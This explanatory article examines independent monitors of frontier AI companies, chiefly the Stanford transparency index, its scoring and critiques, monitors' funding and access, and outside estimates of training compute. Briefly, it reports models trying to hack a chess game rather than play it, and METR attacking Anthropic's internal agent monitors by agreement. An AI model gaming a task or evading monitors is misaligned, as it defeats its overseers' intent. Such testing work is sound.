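# Independent monitoring of frontier AI companies without regulatory power

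## Who reports on AI companies without legal power over them?

Independent monitors of frontier AI companies measure what the companies do and publish the results. They have no legal authority over the companies, which can leave their questions unanswered without breaking the law. Most monitors work at university centres or non-profit institutes, and some sit on expert panels. They score how much a company discloses, estimate figures it keeps private, test its models and record what goes wrong when the models are used.

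Independent monitors study foundation models, which learn from broad data and which people can adapt to many uses. The EU's legal term for them is "general-purpose AI models". The main kind is the large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds models at or near the highest current level of capability.

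Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) work with colleagues elsewhere on one of the longest-running scorecards, which grades how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition and covers thirteen companies. HAI also publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, collects data on models, chips, data centres and company revenues, and writes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on the way to losing control of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit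 that also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, convenes a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports, many of them from the press, of harm in which an AI system played a part.

Few groups do this monitoring, and some of them work together. Epoch AI lists a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of AI development, and a software engineering benchmark that it built with METR. When two monitors publish the same figure, they may have taken it from the same source, which is worth checking.

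### How a company builds and releases a model

Epoch AI says it does its data work because a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, while everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. Which information stays with those few people depends on the stage of the work.

A developer first collects enormous amounts of text. It copies web pages with programs called crawlers, takes public datasets, licenses archives from publishers, reuses what its customers type, pays people to write examples, and has existing models generate more. An outsider can spot a crawler visiting a website and may read about a licensing deal in the newspaper, but only the company knows how much text came from each source, what it threw away, and the terms the paid writers worked under.

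In pre-training, the next stage, a program feeds the model passages of text, the model predicts the next fragment of each, and the program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. There are many billions of weights, and adjusting them takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders care about it because it drives cost and, roughly, capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, explains that lawmakers can also use training compute as a threshold for deciding which models a rule covers. The company has the training logs and also knows how much compute went into experiments before the final run, a total that Wan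 and colleagues ask for separately.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and mathematical or programming tasks where software can check the result. During this stage, the company determines what the model will refuse and what it will be best at. Customers can see how the finished model behaves, but they can't see the instructions to the raters or the scoring rules unless the company publishes them.

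Then staff test the model's abilities and its dangers, such as how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack. Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. A reader of the system card cannot tell which tests the company ran but left out, or whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may show little more than that the model had memorized the answers. Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies they studied adequately disclosed this overlap.

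A company can release a model in three main ways. It can put the model in a public app, offer an API (an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model for a usage-based fee), or publish the weights so that anyone with the right hardware can run the model. With an app or an API, the model stays on servers that the company controls, and the company can change it at any time. Open weights let outsiders examine the model itself, but they do not show how it was developed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, as quite opaque about their practices.

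Once people are using a model, the company's logs show who uses it, for what, and how often the company has to block misuse. But the developer of an open-weight model may have little idea what others do with their copies, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking the sites that host models for download counts instead. Some models are never released to the public. A company can use one internally without telling anyone, and testing its public products would not reveal it.

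### Four sources of outside knowledge

A monitor's easiest source is what a company publishes or provides on request. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported for the 2024 edition of the Stanford index that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Wan and colleagues note that it no longer gave these figures in 2025. Monitors have to rely on the company's word for disclosed facts like these, and the company can stop providing them.

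Training a large model also leaves traces outside the company, because the developer must buy or rent chips, use electricity and spend a great deal of money, all of which involve other parties. Epoch AI uses such traces to track data centres, and in *Work with our experts* it offers to monitor sites not yet in its database. A site's electricity supply limits how many chips can run there, and the number of chips, their speed and their running time limit how many operations they can perform. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's compute without anyone's permission, which is the method's main strength, but the estimate alone does not show whether the chips are training one model, training several, or answering customers' questions.

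A third source is the product itself. Palisade Research, a non-profit, set publicly available models to play chess against a strong opponent and found that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tried to hack the game instead of playing it (cited by Bommasani and colleagues). Others can repeat such a test as long as the same model remains available. But companies' terms of service often prohibit this research, so testers risk losing their accounts or even being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

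The remaining source is access that a company grants. METR's *Featured Research* includes a March 2026 study in which METR, by agreement, attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, which cannot be reached through a customer account. Few monitors get such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. Where companies gave more, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in arguing for deeper access, though that does not make their description of current practice wrong. Access granted by a company also comes with confidentiality rules. Under those that METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly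 involved are allowed to know which developer's unreleased model they are working on.

Employees sometimes speak out as well, but no one can plan an annual report around that.

Verifying a company's statement means checking it against evidence the company does not control. None of these sources does this automatically. An evaluator who visits the company and reads documents the company selected knows more than the public, but may still be relying on the company's word.

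### Four meanings of "independent"

People call monitors "independent" in at least four senses, and a monitor can be independent in one sense while depending heavily on companies in another.

A monitor is independent in ownership if it does not belong to the company and its staff do not work there. Bommasani and colleagues call a developer's own testers the first party, its contractors the second party, and outsiders the third party. However, people do move from monitors to the companies they assess. In October 2025, Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 Stanford index, took a job at Google, which the index scores. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all scores before then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Those steps are a sensible remedy for one edition, but they do not address the wider problem that the companies are natural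 next employers for people with these skills.

Financial independence is harder to maintain. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies bill for use of their models, from the companies it assesses. Epoch AI takes money from AI companies. It lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and OpenAI commissioned its best-known product, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI says that before accepting a job, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

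Philanthropic funding also creates dependence. Epoch AI lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, total about $47.8 million since 2022, over 90% of the value of all listed gifts with a stated amount. Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million of that in October 2026 alone. A monitor in this position can risk annoying an AI company, but its accounts can't show whether it could risk annoying its main donor.

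What a monitor can do in practice depends on its access to computers, funds and models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over these resources from authority over the design of a test. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises, and found that evaluators with authority only over design never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and are named on the report, but no document shows that Kenya ran a model. The sample is small, and documents alone cannot show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests by itself. The distinction still applies well beyond Africa, because any monitor that relies on a company's free credits can lose the means to run the tests it designs.

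Control over publication is the last sense of independence, and perhaps the one readers notice least. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the limits on METR's control. Participating companies could have material removed, sometimes without any mark in the text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval. It also offered a "silent exit option", which, judging by its name, let a company drop out without public notice. METR writes that its need for good relations with companies influenced this design and how hard it resisted redactions, and that it held back some unflattering claims. So a monitor that accepts no fee for an assessment and has the final say over its text may still soften that text so that companies will work with it again.

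Written terms can partly make up for an evaluator's lack of legal power, but only if the company agrees to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and developers agree on rights of access before a review starts, so that a company cannot narrow them once the findings become awkward.

### Five powers of formal oversight

Formal oversight is supervision by a public authority with legal powers over the company. Five powers matter here, and a single disputed number, such as a new model's training compute, is enough to show how they differ.

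- **To demand information.** The authority can require the company to state the number by a certain date, and refusal is itself an offence.
- **To inspect.** Officials can read the logs, visit the data centre and question staff, and the company does not choose what they see.
- **To verify.** The authority can compare the number with evidence from elsewhere, such as a chip supplier's delivery records or an electricity company's bills.
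- **To order changes.** It can make the company correct a false figure, or delay or withdraw the model.
- **To punish.** It can fine the company or bring it before a court.

A public authority may have some of these powers and lack others. Monitors have no legal right to any of them, though verification is a partial exception because anyone with good outside evidence can check a company's claim. The law can provide a way to get that evidence. Without it, a company may do best to stay silent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that lawmakers require companies to share what evaluators need, and that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence", so that companies can't pass a test by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies, with governments setting minimum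 standards and penalising negligent or misleading audits.

A state body does not automatically have any of the five powers. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before their public release. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It has public money, some of which it donates to METR, and links to the national security services. It tests models because companies let it. A written statement to the UK Parliament describes its work as rooted in partnerships with frontier companies. The government also has other reasons to stay on good terms with these companies. When it announced the institute's new focus on security, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic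 on using AI in public services.

In a Commons exchange of May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough, and the minister pointed to the rules that apply to AI at the point of use. In August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. Because its testing is voluntary, the institute is a monitor without legal power, though a well-connected one. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, but a developer could still refuse to have its next model tested.

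## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score what companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies publish or provide on request. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT checks that material against 100 yes-or-no questions about how the company builds, releases and monitors its main model. A company earns one point for each question its own statements answer well enough, for a total score out of 100.

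The team published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In April 2026, Stanford's AI Index still gave the December 2025 average as the latest result, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The 2025 scores are therefore current, but they cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

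### From questions to scores

An indicator is a question with a stated scoring rule. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (training data, the people who prepare it, compute, energy and money), 30 on the model itself (its design, abilities, risks and release) and 36 on its use (who uses it, for what, and how the company enforces its rules). For each indicator, the team writes a short definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of a good answer.

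The notes set out how much a company has to disclose. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), a page from the previous edition, gives IBM's answer on the size of its training data as "2.5 trillion tokens", a token being a fragment of text. The notes required a number in a suitable unit, to one significant figure, with separate numbers for text, images and other material. IBM got the point without having to show that the number was right. The space for a justification holds only "Not disclosed", so readers can't tell what satisfied the scorers.

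For 2025, the team kept only nine indicators unchanged. Another 55 are new, and the other 36 are old ones that the team altered, merged or split. Where companies had previously disclosed nothing, the team often narrowed the question, for instance to the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

In late April 2025, the team contacted 23 developers. Seven (30%) agreed to write their own reports, compared with 74% for the 2024 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team wrote reports on six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It did not score the remaining ten. Wan and colleagues name nine of these. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. xAI therefore received a low public score without writing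 a report, while Microsoft and Nvidia received no score. The published average covers only the thirteen selected companies, and the industry as a whole may well be less open than they are.

The seven companies that wrote reports had four weeks to answer all 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request. They could include facts they had never published, because the team puts the reports online. For the other six companies, team members searched company websites, code repositories, model documentation, research papers and filings with regulators. They accepted only what the company itself had said. A newspaper report about a company's licensing deal with a publisher, for example, would not have earned the company a point. Stanford CRFM (2025) collects all thirteen reports.

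The team also built an AI agent to search for the same six companies' disclosures. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches within the company's own sites and open PDF files such as system cards. It then returned the evidence it found, what was missing, and a suggested score with reasons. Team members compared this evidence with their own. On average, the agent found relevant information they had missed on 13 indicators per company, and they found information the agent had missed on 8.

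The agent did best on questions about use, where a company may scatter its answers over many short web pages. It did worse on data and compute, which required close reading of a few long documents. It also brought back material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check everything. Wan and colleagues state that no AI system proposed or determined any published score. This matters because the agent ran on Claude 4, whose developer, Anthropic, was one of the six companies under study. The comparison also showed that the human searchers overlooked relevant material on about one indicator in eight, even though they were careful and knew the field.

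The team made 1,300 scoring decisions, covering thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Two members scored each one separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. They settled the other 138 by discussion. The agreement rate overstates how consistent the scoring was, because most answers were a clear no. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as the team's initial scoring, would have agreed on roughly 57% of decisions. The actual rate is well above that, which suggests that the rules are fairly clear. But 138 disagreements are more than ten per company, so the two-point gap between Google and Amazon in the final ranking means very little.

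Each company then received its provisional scores, with reasons, and had a week to send a first response. Many exchanged long emails with the team or arranged meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. Across all thirteen companies, scores rose by a total of about 126 points, almost a quarter of all the points in the final results. A few of the changes came from the team applying its rules more evenly. A company that doesn't respond can expect a lower score than one that contests its scores, even if both have published the same information.

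### Two indicators worked through

One indicator is whether the company discloses the amount of compute used in the model's final training run. Scorers award the point only if the company states the amount itself.

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, satisfied the compute indicator. Meta came close, reporting 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips in its documentation for Llama 4. An engineer could turn that into a rough number of operations by assuming how hard the chips were working, but that would be an outside estimate, and Meta received no point. AI21 Labs also received no point for saying that it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Google wrote that it does not publish how much compute it used.

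IBM and Writer are also the only companies that disclosed what their models cost. IBM put one of its Granite models at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, mostly for compute. IBM's breakdown shows how little of a model's cost the final run may account for, but neither company is a frontier developer. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models with the highest estimated training compute are the most secretive about it, so the point for disclosing compute goes to companies whose compute worries regulators least.

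Another indicator is whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the questions it uses to test the model's abilities. The company has to produce this figure by searching an enormous body of text for the test questions or close copies of them, deciding what counts as a match, and counting the matches. An outsider cannot do this without the training data, even if the model's weights are open.

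None of the thirteen companies met this indicator, not even IBM, which got every point available on data and compute. Twelve companies, all except Midjourney, published results of ability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat those tests.

Both indicators are worth exactly one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all thirteen companies do.

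### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69. The table gives each company's total and its points in three groups of indicators on which companies disclosed very little. Data properties covers the size and make-up of the training data and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. Compute includes hardware, energy, carbon emissions and water. Usage data covers how much people use the model, where they use it and what they use it for, and how the company deletes their data.

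| Company | Model | Who wrote the report | Total (of 100) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Usage data (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
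| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Index team | 32 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Index team | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues give two totals each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses 46 and 31 because only this pair gives the published average of 40.69. It also matches the 11.2-point gap they report between companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and those that did not. The lower values are probably left over from an earlier draft.

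Companies earned 15% of the available points on data properties, 25% on usage data and 26% on compute. These averages overstate how much most of them disclosed, because IBM and Writer earned more than half of the points awarded in each group. The other eleven companies earned about 5% on data properties, 13% on usage data and 12% on compute. More than half of their compute points came from naming whose computers they had used, which a company that owns its data centres can do without giving anything up.

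Scores are much higher where a company has its own reasons to publish. On average, companies earned 69% of the points on how they release a model, 69% on acceptable use rules, and 75% on protections for the businesses and people who use the model. Lawyers want terms of use in case of a dispute, and customers need to know when a model will change. The same motive may explain why IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product and so have reason to ask where the data came from. But Amazon also fits that description and scored only 39. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation reflects each company's choices, since current conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure.

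Similar totals can hide very different disclosures. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but they received the same mark on only 53 of the 100 indicators, and both earned a point on just ten. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about risks, safety measures and rules for users, but earned no points for information about the model's basic design. DeepSeek earned three of the four points for information about the model, but none for protecting the businesses that build on it. A reader interested in how a model was made should therefore rank the two companies in the opposite order from a reader interested in how a company treats its users.

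### What a point does not show

A company earns a point when it makes a statement that meets the written rule. The team does not check the statement against training logs, electricity bills or any other evidence, so IBM would still have its point even if its cost figure were wrong by half.

Developers can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information a question asks for. A developer that rents computers may not know how much electricity they used, because the cloud company has that figure. Since 2025, the team has given the point if the developer says that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. The team generally also gives the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the contract. This is fair to small companies and tells the public whom to ask, but the energy use remains unknown.

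This rule probably explains why the table gives Writer all five points for usage data, including one for the amount of use. Yet Wan and colleagues write that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and that IBM and Writer said they lack such information from the businesses that deploy their models. Writer seems to have earned the point by explaining why it had no number.

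A company can also earn a point by saying that it does not do something. When asked for the five largest sources of customer data in its training material, IBM replied that it does not use customers' prompts from its watsonx service to train Granite. That answer is useful, perhaps more so to a customer than a list would have been. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether a company described its use of customer data or denied using any.

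The largest difficulty in comparing companies is that some wrote their own reports, while the Index team wrote the rest. The seven company-written reports average 54 points and the six team-written ones average 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a company can disclose things that no search would have found, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the indicators about data, compute and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all. Their other explanation is that secretive companies are less willing to write a report.

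To separate the two, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or a log of changes to the model. Writing a report should make no difference to these. Companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally narrower than the one in the totals, largely because all thirteen companies satisfied two of the indicators, the change log and the terms of use. It is therefore weak evidence that the report itself accounts for much of the difference in the totals. On the other four indicators, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, a ratio much closer to the one in the totals. The companies that wrote reports do seem to have been more open to begin with, though thirteen companies and four indicators are too few to be confident.

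Writing its own report doesn't guarantee a company a good score either. Excluding IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the company-written reports average 36.5. The team wrote Anthropic's report, and Anthropic scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which wrote their own. Anthropic did, however, engage extensively with the team during the reply phase.

### EleutherAI's critique and how well it has aged

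Within a month of the first edition, EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, published a detailed essay by four writers attacking it. They argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, not how transparent it is. To many researchers, a project is transparent if others can examine its data, download the model and repeat its tests. The critics estimated that a project whose developers put all their effort into this kind of transparency could score as low as 30.

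Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from BigScience, a large research collaboration. The index team had scored it as the flagship model of Hugging Face, a company whose staff took part in the project. The critics went through the questions again and arrived at 85%, in a year when the highest score for any company was 54. They had several kinds of complaint about the original marks:

- The scorers had missed published information. They marked BLOOM-Z as silent on who owned its computers, although its research paper gave the answer.
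- They had taken away at least seven points for missing rules on users and behaviour that, according to the critics, the model's licence already contained.
- More than ten questions, such as how many people the model affected, made no sense for a freely downloadable research model.

The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which gave them a stake in the outcome. Nathan Lambert, one of the four, published an earlier version of the essay, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), in his newsletter. He gave BLOOM-Z 87% and complained that the index did not reward open weights, but it did include a point for full access to the model. In the revised essay, the critics acknowledge the oversight and lower the score to 85%. The correction is small, but it shows that the critics could make scoring errors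 just as the index team could. The 85% is best read as an interested party's estimate of what the official score should have been.

In a reply quoted in the revised essay, the index team answered the complaint about open weights by saying that releasing them helped a developer satisfy six indicators, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics then found that GPT-4 had received five of those six points, even though OpenAI has never released its weights. The critics were right about this, since releasing the weights was itself worth only one point, and by their count weights and data together were worth three out of 100.

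The team also said it would give points to a developer for stating that it did not store or sell user data. The critics objected that researchers should not have to deny in writing everything they might be accused of. That objection is reasonable for a finished research project with nobody left to fill in forms, but it is much weaker for a company, because customers and courts can hold a company to a public denial. Lambert adds that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's creators, privately acknowledged that the method had flaws and said the team had preferred to do something despite them.

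The 2025 edition addresses more of the critique than these replies did, and Lambert was one of three outside researchers who reviewed its indicators. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a clear but possibly incomplete description of what its model could do. It must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have, and only seven companies did. For a test to count as repeatable, the company must publish the code and the prompts. The critics had said that overlapping questions gave extra weight to risks, limitations and trustworthiness, and the team merged those questions. The 2025 edition also reports how much scores changed during the reply phase, as the critics had asked.

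The clearest improvement is in how the index scores OpenAI. The critics had been indignant that GPT-4 received half the points for its methods and basic properties when OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. In 2025, OpenAI received none of the four points for information about o3, and at most three of the 34 for data, compute and other inputs. Its total score was 35, but it no longer earned points for vague statements about the model's design.

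To avoid confusing research projects with products, the team now scores only companies, and Wan and colleagues describe the index as a measure of the transparency of AI companies. This is a reasonable answer that concedes much of the critics' case, since they had said the index really measured companies. But it leaves no comparison with the projects that disclose the most. IBM's 95 looks like the limit of what is possible partly because nobody has scored a fully open academic model on the same questions.

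Other objections still apply. Releasing a model's weights still earns one point, and two more are available for giving outsiders access to the data or describing it well enough to reproduce. The team argues that open weights do not make a company transparent, and the low scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba support this. But publishing weights, which outsiders can check, earns the same single point as publishing a number of training operations that they cannot verify. In their essay, the critics also objected to a question about detecting machine-written text because no reliable method existed for it, and the 2025 edition has a similar question. The team still publishes each score as a single number, although the critics had asked it to show uncertainty where scorers disagreed.

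The ranking also did not match the prediction of critics who called the index a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies would hire people to write documents for each item on the checklist while newcomers fell behind. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third, while Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily afford report writers, finished between fifth and ninth. The large companies did better on policies for users, where Wan and colleagues think their greater resources helped, but they did not use those resources to disclose their data or compute.

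The critics also warned that companies would learn to write for the test, and this warning looks better founded. In 2025, the team gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's disclosures copy the format of the examples. IBM's score of 95 therefore partly reflects how carefully it followed the instructions. Still, IBM's breakdown of its costs is more than any larger company has offered, and a standard format makes companies easier to compare.

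Much of the remaining disagreement is about the purpose of disclosure. The critics at EleutherAI wanted researchers to be able to study a model and build on it, while the Stanford team wants the public to know how powerful companies behave. An index meant for monitoring companies should include questions about users, policies and complaints. The critics' doubts about combining everything into a single score apply to either purpose, and the results for individual topics are more informative than the ranking.

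### The team's own interests

Wan and colleagues declare more than most research papers do. Besides Kevin Klyman's move to Google, they list these ties:

- Percy Liang was a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023 and is a co-founder of Together AI, an AI company outside the index. He was also a post-doctoral researcher at Google in 2011 and 2012.
- Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020.
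- Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and again in 2024.

The other four, Alexander Wan, Betty Xiong, Nestor Maslej and Rishi Bommasani, report no ties to any company in the index. But Bommasani helped write the EU's code of practice, whose signatories the paper compares with other companies. Wan and colleagues mention his role in a footnote to that comparison.

Institutional ties may matter more than individual ones. The two Stanford centres that house the index have relationships with many of the companies it scores, including partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. The team states that these relationships did not affect its methods or results. The results show no general favour towards partners, since Google scored 41. Anyone who doubts IBM's score can read its answers and judge whether they meet the definitions, which is more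 than most rankings allow. A better safeguard would be for people with no connection to either side to rescore a few of the companies. EleutherAI's work on BLOOM-Z comes closest so far, but its writers were defending a model that they or their institutions had helped to build.

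## How do outside researchers estimate what companies keep private?

When a developer leaves a question unanswered, the Stanford team gives it no point. Researchers at Epoch AI instead try to work out the answer for their public databases, using engineering rules, satellite photographs and paperwork that companies filed for other reasons. The most important quantities are a model's training compute and a data centre's electrical capacity, because estimates of energy, carbon and cost mostly follow from them.

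### Counting operations, timing chips and comparing scores

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the researchers arrive at a model's training compute. If the developer has published the number, they copy it. Otherwise they prefer to count the operations, using the model's size and the amount of data it read:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. If the program goes through the data several times, the tokens count each time. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts,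 which use only a few of their parts for each token, so including the idle parts would inflate the result.

If the developer hasn't disclosed the model's size or its data, the researchers turn to the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

The manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed. Chips in a real training run fall well short of it because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who set out both formulas in an earlier article, recommended assuming 30% for large language models but said they were uncertain about the best value. Little evidence is available to settle the question. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, only 22 of the models in its data had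 a utilisation figure.

Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, combines a disclosed figure with assumptions. The developer said that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The peak speed depends on a guess that the training used 16-bit numbers.

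For the most secretive developers, the researchers may have only the model's test results. They take many models whose training compute is known, fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and use the curves to estimate how much compute would usually produce the secretive developer's scores. They check the result by repeating the estimate with some scores left out, and they factor in whatever they know about the developer's chip supply. The method assumes that the compared models turn compute into ability about equally well, so for leading models of 2024, the researchers used only comparison models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They also warn against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since that would be circular.

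Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that the assumption has become harder to defend. They give the perplexity of its models after pre-training, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Anyone who inferred compute from test scores during those years could easily have mistaken that progress for a much larger pre-training run. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI admits that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact.

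Epoch AI labels each record by how far it could be from the truth, with 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. If a speculative estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the true value is probably between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁷. The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what. The labels cover only estimation errors, so a number the developer reported counts as "Confident" even if nobody has checked it.

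### Llama 4, estimated twice

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 4 for an outsider to use both formulas. The figures are in the model card, a technical summary that Meta published with the models and that NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) reproduces. Meta reported a combined 7.38 million hours on H100 chips for two models, Scout and Maverick. Each has 17 billion active parameters, but Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion.

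The hardware estimate starts from the hours, which come to 2.66 × 10¹⁰ seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed 2.66 × 10²⁵ operations. At 25 to 40% utilisation, the total is roughly 0.7 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This utilisation range is a little below Epoch AI's usual 30 to 50%, which would give 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the chips in a mixture-of-experts model spend extra time passing data to each other.

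Counting operations gives 6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion for Scout, or 4.1 × 10²⁴, and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick.

| | Chip-hours (disclosed) | Tokens (disclosed) | Estimate from the count, FLOP | Estimate from the hardware, FLOP | Utilisation at which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 5.0 million | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 to 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| Maverick | 2.38 million | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 to 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 26% |
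| Both | 7.38 million | 62 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 to 10.6 × 10²⁴ | 24% |

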